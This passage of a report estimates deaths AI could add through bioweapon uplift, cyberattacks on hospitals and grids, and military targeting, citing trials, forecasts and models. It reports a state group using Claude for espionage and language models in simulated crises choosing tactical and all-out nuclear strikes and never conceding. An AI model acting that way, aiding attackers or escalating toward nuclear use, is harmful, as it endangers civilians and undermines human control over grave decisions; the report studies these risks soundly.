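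The partial results look somewhat better for the models. Participants who had them did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few participants had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants with models thought less of the models in week eight than in week two.

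Before the results came out, the institute's 77 forecasters had predicted how many novices would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
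| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nearly everyone's forecast of the trial's result was too high, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast for a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

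The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat in 2026 in which 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. This would be a fivefold *uplift*, meaning the extra ability to do something harmful that a person gets from AI. Their median estimate of the risk was then 0.7%, rising to 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded. A large jump in what beginners can do in a lab would therefore raise the forecast by a much smaller factor, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials, secrecy and a pathogen that spreads. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected only 7% of novices with models to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

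Those were forecasts about progress in AI, though, and the same institute had recently found that an earlier panel of experts had underestimated AI on the virology test, expecting its results years later than they came. The forecasters made the opposite mistake about lab work, overestimating how much AI would help beginners. It isn't clear which mistake is more likely in forecasts for 2030.

### What the trial can tell us about 2026 models

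The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants got only in the later weeks. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and whose staff helped run the trial, recommended repeating such studies about every six months. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

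The best evidence on what a repeat might find comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. One of the core tasks included a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer, and the models often got it wrong. That choice did not depend on *tacit knowledge*, the feel for lab work that comes only with practice, though many people had taken the 2025 result to mean that this was what beginners lacked. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) completed the task.

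If all 60 had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed that task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who spotted or avoided the models' mistakes may also have been better in the lab. Doubling the success rate on one task would also not double it for all three. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift than the first did, and perhaps more than the forecasters expected.

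Some other differences from a real attack made the trial easier. Participants had a fully equipped lab and an inventory of materials, they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project, and nobody was trying to catch them. But they also had only four hours a day for eight weeks and could not study at home. Many used the models badly, and four in ten never uploaded a picture of their work. A determined attacker could take longer and learn to use the tools properly. METR notes that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world.

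AI companies now describe their models as more helpful to would-be attackers than the trial would suggest. According to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as on the cusp of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic judged in 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about the earlier Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

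These judgments are about capability and don't include a probability of attack. The public versions also have protections that the trial removed. Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, and its more widely available Fable models pass some biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says an August update narrowed this filter and cut these handovers by about 85%, mainly so that ordinary health and education questions would get through.

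Outside assessments are more mixed. In October 2026, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported the warning alongside findings from the UK AI Security Institute, in whose tests models improved on biology questions but still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviewed tests of this kind and focused on how far they are from estimating real-world risk.

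### How many people would an epidemic kill?

According to the 2025 survey, AI would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. That is an extra 1,200 expected deaths a year if such an epidemic kills 100,000 people, 12,000 if it kills one million, and 1.2 million if it kills 100 million. The survey had no question about which of these tolls was most likely.

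Most of the expected deaths from AI-enabled biological weapons would come from an epidemic that keeps spreading. Past attacks are a poor guide to that toll because they involved weapons that stop killing when the material runs out. According to Transformer, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. If AI led to ten attacks like this a year, they would kill about 50 people. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, mentions a worse case, Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons program, which killed hundreds of people in the 1970s. But anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, and no terrorist has ever successfully used a disease that does.

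For those, Righetti uses natural epidemics as a guide. One study of outbreaks since 1600 found that their sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which larger events become steadily rarer but never rare enough to ignore. For epidemics above 100,000 deaths, a simple version is:

P(toll > x) = (100,000 / x)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly epidemics become less likely as they get larger. An epidemic ten times as large is a tenth as likely if α is 1, and about a third as likely if α is 0.5. The table below applies this to the extra 1.2 points, with the death toll capped at a world population of 8 billion.

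| α | Chance that an epidemic kills over 100 million | Average toll | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.1 million | 14,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 6.7 million | 80,000 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 28 million | 340,000 |

These are illustrations rather than fits to data, but there is some reason to favor the middle row. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought an engineered pathogen was a fifth as likely to kill 10% of humanity as to kill 1%, which corresponds to an α of about 0.7. A change in α too small to detect from a few centuries of epidemics changes expected deaths by a factor of 25, which is more than the whole disagreement over how to interpret the virology test does.

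Righetti's own estimate is lower, at 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The historical sources and forecasts he compares mostly imply an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million, and excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. He counts epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, so the average for those that kill more than 100,000 would be somewhat higher.

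A deliberate epidemic might also differ from a natural one. An attacker might choose whichever virus is easiest to make, which need not be the deadliest. The forecasters Righetti consulted, especially the specialists, thought that human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were much less likely than the historical pattern implies. But a deliberate epidemic is also less likely than a natural one to be mild, because the attacker is trying to kill people. Experts using AI could change these expectations most, because they might make pathogens with no natural counterpart.

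### Which of these deaths are misuse?

The forecasts include accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, as well as deliberate ones, because Parry and colleagues define both as "human-caused". For example, anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and some scientists suspect that the influenza pandemic of 1977 began with a laboratory strain. Some of the 0.3% baseline therefore reflects the risk of accidents rather than attacks.

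AI could also raise the risk of leaks if it leads more people to work with dangerous viruses. This report counts leaks from legitimate research as accidents and leaks from secret weapons projects as misuse. Neither survey separates the two, so the figures above, taken at face value, are an upper limit on misuse deaths from large epidemics.

Righetti's model helps here because it counts only deliberate attacks. It covers "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people. It multiplies how many people could make a known virus, how many of those would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people would then die. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide could make such a virus without AI's help, and that the annual chance of an epidemic is then 0.15%. He then supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make an influenza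 virus in the lab and helps them plan an attack. This raises the number of capable people to 981,000 and the annual chance of an epidemic to about 1%. The risk grows proportionally less than the number of capable people because Righetti thinks trained biologists, many of whom are already capable, are more likely to try than others.

In deaths, this is an increase from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower figures, from 2,000 to 8,000. If AI also helped discover new viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to about 50,000. These are all medians from simulations with a very wide spread. The 14,000, for example, has a range of 1,200 to 305,000. The means, which matter for expected deaths, would be higher. Simply multiplying his central probability by his central toll gives about 26,000 deaths a year with AI's help.

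His scenario has not clearly happened. The Active Site trial found nothing like a 10-point gain with mid-2025 models, although it used different tasks and a shorter period. The estimate also leaves out larger terrorist groups and governments, so Righetti regards it as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from models that do reach that level. (He also worked on the 2025 survey and on the Active Site trial, so the three are less independent than they look.)

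### Is skill or motive the bottleneck?

The best argument for doubting that AI will add many deaths is that biological attacks may have been held back by a lack of motive rather than a lack of skill, in which case teaching more people how to start an epidemic won't matter much. American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Terrorists usually want attention for a cause, and bombs are an easier way to get it. A contagious disease would also kill the attacker's own supporters, which may be why al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had their scientists work on weapons that don't spread.

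*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also argued that existing studies were often speculative and used immature methods. The trial has since addressed part of this criticism, and its result was closer to what the skeptics expected.

Worried experts reply that the lack of past attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If Righetti's 89,000 people had all been capable for the past 20 years, that would be about 1.8 million person-years. At 0.3 attempts per million person-years, the highest rate he uses for any group, we should expect only about half an attempt over that period, and most attempts would not start an epidemic. The absence of attacks rules out a much higher rate, but it doesn't distinguish this rate from zero. With 981,000 capable people, the same rate would mean an attempt every three or four years.

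Interest in biological weapons may also have been greater than the public record shows. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the United States intend to use ricin, a poison, which is over 30 times the rate of public incidents. Terrorists also copy each other's methods, so one successful attack could raise the rate of attacks for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that if enough malicious but otherwise average people get an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it.

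The skeptics seem to be right that lack of motive limits the risk. But even if each capable person is unlikely to attempt an attack, more attacks should be expected when ten times as many people are capable. Evidence that the newly capable people almost never try would defeat this argument. No such evidence is public, though governments may know more than they publish.

The two sides agree more about experts. Most of the biosecurity specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about beginners, and a disgruntled virologist with AI is a likelier threat than a random person with a grudge. METR says that the Active Site trial did not test the threat from experts and that studies with expert teams will be much harder to run. The trial's reassuring result therefore applies to beginners, whom many specialists worried about less. The deadliest cases depend mostly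 on experts, and nobody has studied them in a lab.

The forecasts imply that AI adds about 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk with strong safeguards, 0.4 if it makes novices five times as successful, and 1.2 if the 2025 panel was right about the virology test. With an average toll of between 2.5 million and 7 million, the first two give roughly 2,500 to 28,000 additional deaths a year, and the third gives up to about 84,000. The lower figures look more plausible for the next few years, because the forecasters who had seen the trial put the risk from all human causes together at only 0.2%. New evidence of large uplift, especially for experts, would be a good reason to raise the estimate. For comparison, simulations by Madhav and colleagues put average deaths from respiratory pandemics at 2.5 million a year, about 30 times the highest of these figures.

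## How many people could AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure kill?

Cyberattacks and infrastructure errors topped the Forecasting Research Institute's list of likely causes for an AI-related event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. An attack on a hospital or a power grid could reach either threshold, but it would not spread like an epidemic. The harm mostly ends once engineers restore the system. The death toll therefore depends on how long the system is down and how many people rely on it to survive.

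### From break-in to death

Most network break-ins kill nobody. An attacker first has to get into a network, often by fooling an employee with a fake email or exploiting a known flaw in common software. The attacker then has to reach the machines that control physical equipment. Power companies normally keep the controls for the grid on a separate network from their office computers, so someone who can read the company's email still can't cut off the power. Many criminals never try to reach the controls, because they can demand a ransom for stolen data alone.

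Attackers who do cause an outage then have to contend with repair crews. In December 2015, hackers linked to Russia cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and workers restored it within about six hours by operating the switches by hand. Operators can also catch an attack on a water system before it hurts anyone. In 2021, a worker in Oldsmar, Florida, noticed that someone had raised the setting for lye in the town's water to a dangerous level, and reversed it at once. (Officials blamed a hacker, but a former city manager later said that an employee had probably done it by mistake.)

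The first people to die in a blackout are often those who rely on electrical equipment at home. On April 28, 2025, most of Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. According to Euro Weekly News' *Spain's 2025 blackout one year on* (2026), eight people died as a direct result. An elderly couple and their son died from fumes after running a generator indoors to power medical equipment. A candle started a fire that killed a woman in Madrid, and other people died when their ventilators or oxygen machines failed. A longer outage would endanger many more people because homes would become too cold or hot, water pumps would stop and hospitals would run out of generator fuel.

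### Deaths from hospital ransomware

Ransomware locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. In a hospital, it can cut doctors off from patient records, scans and drug-dispensing systems. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, to examine patients who were already in the hospital when staff discovered the attack.

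These patients' risk of dying in the hospital rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 21%, compared with patients at other hospitals in the same state. Compared with patients at hospitals that were attacked later, it rose by 1.2 points, or 36%. The increase was 36–55% in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care. The overall increase is 34–38% in the version published in 2026, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

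It isn't clear how much life these patients lost. McGlave and colleagues found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients may have been close to death already, or the 30-day measure may be too noisy to show the effect. The disruption was short, with patient numbers falling by 17–25% in the first week and recovering within two or three weeks.

Attacks might also harm patients at nearby hospitals, which take in the diverted ambulances. During a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two neighboring emergency departments had more patients and longer waits, according to the American Hospital Association (2023). AlgeriaTech's *The Line Has Been Crossed* reports that the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near a 2021 attack. A single attack involves few cardiac arrests, though, so 4.5%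 could mean one survivor out of 22. Across all 74 attacks, McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at neighboring hospitals.

Officials have rarely linked a particular death to a cyberattack. In 2025, King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a 2024 ransomware attack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to a patient's death by delaying a test result. SecureWorld (2024) describes an American lawsuit over a baby's death, in which the hospital denied responsibility and then settled. The short list of official cases is weak evidence that few people have died, because nobody can say which patients would have lived if the computers had worked. ThreatDown, a security vendor, cites a statistical estimate that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, which is less than one per attack.

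### Deaths from blackouts

Blackouts affect far more people than hospital attacks, but short ones kill a very small share of them. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimate that 167 more people than expected died in Spain on the day of the outage and the next two days, with a range of 28 to 300. They found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway.

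Even the three-day increase might be partly chance. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimate it at 147 deaths, with a range that includes zero, and note that similar increases have appeared in other years. The blackout wasn't an attack. The expert panel in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* blamed a combination of technical problems, including poor voltage control. But if attackers caused an outage of the same length in the same weather, it would probably kill a similar number of people.

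Cold weather and a longer outage can make a blackout much deadlier. In February 2021, a winter storm left about 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses without power, some of them for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, mostly from cold, while a BuzzFeed News analysis of excess deaths estimated about 700. During the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, accidental deaths more than doubled and other deaths rose by 25%, according to research cited by Konstantinoudis and Riou.

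Some warnings about a long grid failure involve far higher tolls. The best known is that 90% of Americans would die within a year. The figure came up at a 2008 congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that can damage electronics. Representative Roscoe Bartlett had read it in an unpublished novel, and he asked William Graham, who chaired a commission on the threat, whether it was realistic. Graham answered that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the country's population. The 90% is therefore based on a rough comparison with life before electricity rather than a model of how people would die. It also assumes that the power stays off everywhere and that nobody adapts or sends help.

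Creating those conditions with a cyberattack would be very hard. Switching off a grid leaves most of the equipment intact. Attackers can sometimes destroy machinery, as American engineers showed in 2007 when they wrecked a generator by sending it harmful commands. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace. But to cause a year-long national failure, attackers would have to destroy a great many machines on networks run by different companies, and then defeat every attempt at a workaround.

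Puerto Rico is a better guide to a long outage. Hurricane Maria cut power to the whole island in 2017, and some residents waited nearly a year to get it back. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about six months, or 0.09% of the population. The same share of the US population would be about 300,000 people. That could be too high, because the hurricane also killed people in other ways, or too low, because Puerto Rico received help from the mainland, which still had power.

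### What AI can do for attackers

AI has become much better at breaking into networks. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the results. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged fewer than two steps, though on a smaller computing budget, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 in late 2025. No model completed the attack until April 2026, when GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. Anthropic has since built stronger models. Anterola and colleagues caution that the test doesn't directly measure success against real targets, and a company network is also quite different from the controls of a power station.

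In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign that targeted about 30 organizations and breached a few of them. Espionage steals information without shutting anything down, so the case shows that AI can help attackers break in, but not that it can help them cause a deadly outage.

### Models that count dollars

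Two groups have tried to estimate how much harm this help could add. Both use the same basic formula, once with AI and once without:

Expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Murray and several of the others work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In their models, an attack is a series of steps and succeeds only if every step does, so a little help at each step adds up. For example, if an attack has four steps and each has a 70% chance of success, the whole attack works 24% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 80%, it works 41% of the time.

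In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm. In two scenarios, states attack American power utilities. In the smaller of the two, tens of thousands of customers lose power for hours or days. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on infrastructure can kill people, but they count only economic harm, "for simplicity." In both utility scenarios the attacker wants to avoid full-scale retaliation, so it has a reason not to kill many people. If the attack were part of a war, any deaths would count as war deaths.

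Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, including both attacks on utilities, a language model was used to simulate five experts. The simulated experts also assessed the ransomware scenario, and the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than they did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The estimates for utilities may therefore be too low.

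Anterola and colleagues start with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. The table combines their ten types of attack into four.

| Type of attack | Annual harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, common malware and ransomware against small companies | $260 billion | $50 billion |
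| Ransomware and data theft at large organizations | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Advanced attacks on well-defended organizations and their suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure and other national-scale attacks | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |

In the model, the attacks most likely to cause a large blackout account for almost none of the harm AI adds, but this depends on the assumption that AI doesn't raise experienced attackers' success rate. Without AI, there are 60 attempts a year to disrupt critical infrastructure, of which 10% succeed and do $3 billion of damage each, for a total of $18 billion. AI adds 2% more attempts, mostly by unskilled newcomers, and only 0.2% of these succeed, which adds about $7 million. If AI also raised the experienced attackers' success rate from 10% to 12%, that would add $3.6 billion, or 500 times as much.

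Anterola and colleagues say they chose these values themselves and made the categories add up to $500 billion, a total that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They take the 60% success rate for ransomware attacks on large organizations directly from the test of Mythos Preview, but multiplying the chances of the individual steps gives only 8%. They estimate that restricting the model to vetted customers would cut the added harm from $68 billion to about $0.3 billion, but this also depends on their guesses about how well the vetting works.

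Dividing either model's damage estimate by the value of a statistical life, about $10 million in the United States, would not give a death count, because it would treat every $10 million theft as a death. A model of deaths would need to estimate how many attacks interrupt care, power or water, how many people each one affects and for how long, and how much the death rate rises. The hospital and blackout studies give some idea of that rise for short outages, but there is very little evidence for outages that last weeks.

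### An illustrative estimate

Ransomware attacks on hospitals may kill roughly 130 people a year. AllMind AI's *‘The Pitt’ shows an ER getting shut down by a cyberattack* cites a tally of 445 attacks on hospitals and clinics in 2025. In the American data from 2016 to 2021, about a fifth of attacks on health care providers affected hospitals, and the same share of 445 would be 89. The estimate of 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients works out at about 0.75 per hospital attack. Doubling that to allow for other patients gives 1.5, or about 130 deaths from 89 attacks. If AI doubled the number of successful attacks, it would add another 130 deaths a year. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds only 12–15% to the harm from ransomware, which would mean 16 to 20 more deaths.

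The blackout probabilities in the next table are invented. The death toll for a two-week blackout is calculated for a country the size of Spain, where about 1,160 people die on a normal day, assuming the death rate triples while the power is off.

| Event | Assumed effect of AI | Deaths | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ransomware | Twice as many successful attacks | 130 a year | 130 |
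| Ten-hour blackout, as in Spain | 1 point higher annual chance | 167 | 2 |
| Winter blackout, as in Texas | 1 point higher annual chance | 700 | 7 |
| Two-week national blackout | 0.1 points higher annual chance | 33,000 | 33 |

The total is about 170 additional deaths a year, compared with roughly 2,500 to 28,000 in the more plausible estimates for biological weapons. A much longer blackout could change this. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance that the United States suffers an outage like Puerto Rico's, that alone would add 300 expected deaths a year. The added chance would have to be about 1 percentage point a year for cyberattacks to match even the low end of the biological range. If the 90% figure is right, an added chance of one in a million would produce the same 300 expected deaths, which is one reason it matters that so little evidence supports that figure.

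### Does AI help defenders as much?

The estimates above leave out the help that AI gives defenders. AI can also help developers find and fix software flaws, filter out fake emails and spot intruders. Anterola and colleagues assume no such help in their main estimate, then test other values. If AI defenses prevented three-quarters of the added harm from scams, common malware and ransomware against small companies, the total would fall from $68 billion to $31 billion. Preventing all of that harm would still leave about $18 billion from more skilled attacks. They believe AI defenses work best against common attacks, but they have no measurements to confirm this. Murray and colleagues leave defense out partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

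Stopping common attacks would also save lives, since fake emails are one of the main ways ransomware gangs get into hospitals. If AI doubled the number of attempts but halved the share that succeed, ransomware would kill no more patients than before. But hospitals may not get that much protection. McGlave and colleagues note that hospitals often run old software and can be slow to install fixes. Publishing a fix also alerts attackers to the flaw, so finding flaws faster could make things worse for whoever installs the fixes last. Over the next few years, AI could easily make banks and large technology companies safer while putting patients at poorly defended hospitals in more danger.

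## How could military AI add to deaths in war?

Armies already use AI in wars that kill tens of thousands of people a year, and it could change how many die in them. It could also turn a crisis into a war through bad advice or automation, or give states more reason to fight by shifting the balance of power. Most of the expected deaths may come from a small change in the risk of nuclear war, although the best-documented deaths are those in existing wars.

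### Targeting in Iran

The war between the United States and Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, shows how quickly an army can strike with AI. American forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite, drone and intelligence data to identify possible targets. The United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

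On the first day, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission held the United States responsible and concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. If so, the weapon hit its intended target, and the mistake was in choosing that target. The White House dismissed the mission's report, and the Pentagon has not published its own.

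Accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry have leaked, though. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Bloomberg reported that the inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images and too much trust in AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* (2026) quotes a news report that mentions an analyst's overlooked remark and intelligence systems that weren't connected to one another. These accounts could all be true, since software could have passed on an outdated record and a person in a hurry could have approved it.

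How many of the 156 deaths AI added depends on what would have happened without it. It added none if planners would have used the same old records and hit the school anyway, but all of them if a slower campaign would have given someone time to notice the children. The US Navy made a comparable mistake without AI in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies what armies already do.

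### More strikes or worse strikes?

American strikes in Somalia can be compared before and after AI arrived. An early version of Maven, which picked out people and vehicles in drone footage, reached American forces there in December 2017. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007. The first two rows of this table come from its data, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

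| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 extra deaths came from more strikes, and the other 19 from more deaths per strike. Neither increase can be attributed to AI alone. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. That could explain both increases. But the data don't show that AI made strikes safer, which its advocates had hoped it would.

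One strike in Syria has a clearer link to AI. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that during the 2019 American raid that killed the Islamic State's leader, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the strike killed two civilians who would probably have lived without Maven, since nobody else had noticed the vehicle. Few other cases are available for comparison, because the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven assisted is classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026).

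Israel's use of AI in Gaza is just as hard to assess. The Lieber Institute at West Point notes that the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported that a system called Lavender marked at least 37,000 people as possible targets in the first six weeks of the war, with an error rate of about 10%. The Israeli military told the Guardian that Lavender is only a database for cross-checking intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledges that outsiders can't settle the question without access to the systems, but its author thinks the evidence suggests that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

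Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but the number killed could be different, because the military may not have attacked everyone Lavender marked, and a strike on a correctly identified fighter can also kill his family and neighbors. The number of bystanders killed depends largely on how many such deaths commanders will accept. One critic quoted in the NZ Herald argued that Israel had raised that limit, and that the higher limit and faster targeting together led to more deaths. The military replied that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 75,000 Palestinian deaths in the war, so if AI tools raised or lowered the toll by even 1%, the difference would be about 750 deaths.

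Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, could change these numbers further. In Ukraine, some drones already steer themselves over the last stretch after an operator has picked the target, so jamming the radio link no longer stops them. More accurate drones may kill fewer civilians than artillery but more soldiers, whose deaths also count toward the total. If drones no longer needed operators, an army could attack with as many as its factories could build. A government that risked fewer of its own soldiers might also be more willing to start a war and to keep fighting.

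The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded about 160,000 deaths from organized violence in 2024. If AI raised that toll by 1%, it would add 1,600 deaths a year, and a 10% rise would add 16,000. Both percentages are made up, and AI could instead reduce deaths. But 16,000 is within the range of 2,500 to 28,000 additional deaths a year for biological weapons, and AI could add that many without a new war starting.

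### Language models in simulated crises

An army that uses AI to find targets may also use it for advice on whether to fight. The most detailed recent test of how language models behave in simulated crises is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

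In 95% of the games, both sides made at least one nuclear signal, such as raising the alert level. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice after it had chosen slightly less extreme options. No model made a concession, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

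Deadlines seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne points out that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have contributed. The games also encouraged boldness because Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable and every game had a winner.

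Models seemed much less prone to escalate in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on crisis escalation. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording to make 9,514 questions, and asked eight models each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model recommended nuclear use in at most 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8–22%.

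GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but recommended them in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a model needs to take only one. A single question also leaves out the pressure that builds over a game as each side responds to the other. Even so, neither figure can be a fixed property of the model.

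Models' recommendations also depend on the details of the question. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That difference may not be an error, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, but inconsistent answers to the same question are harder to defend. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same fictional crisis in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some were far less likely to recommend a strike when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

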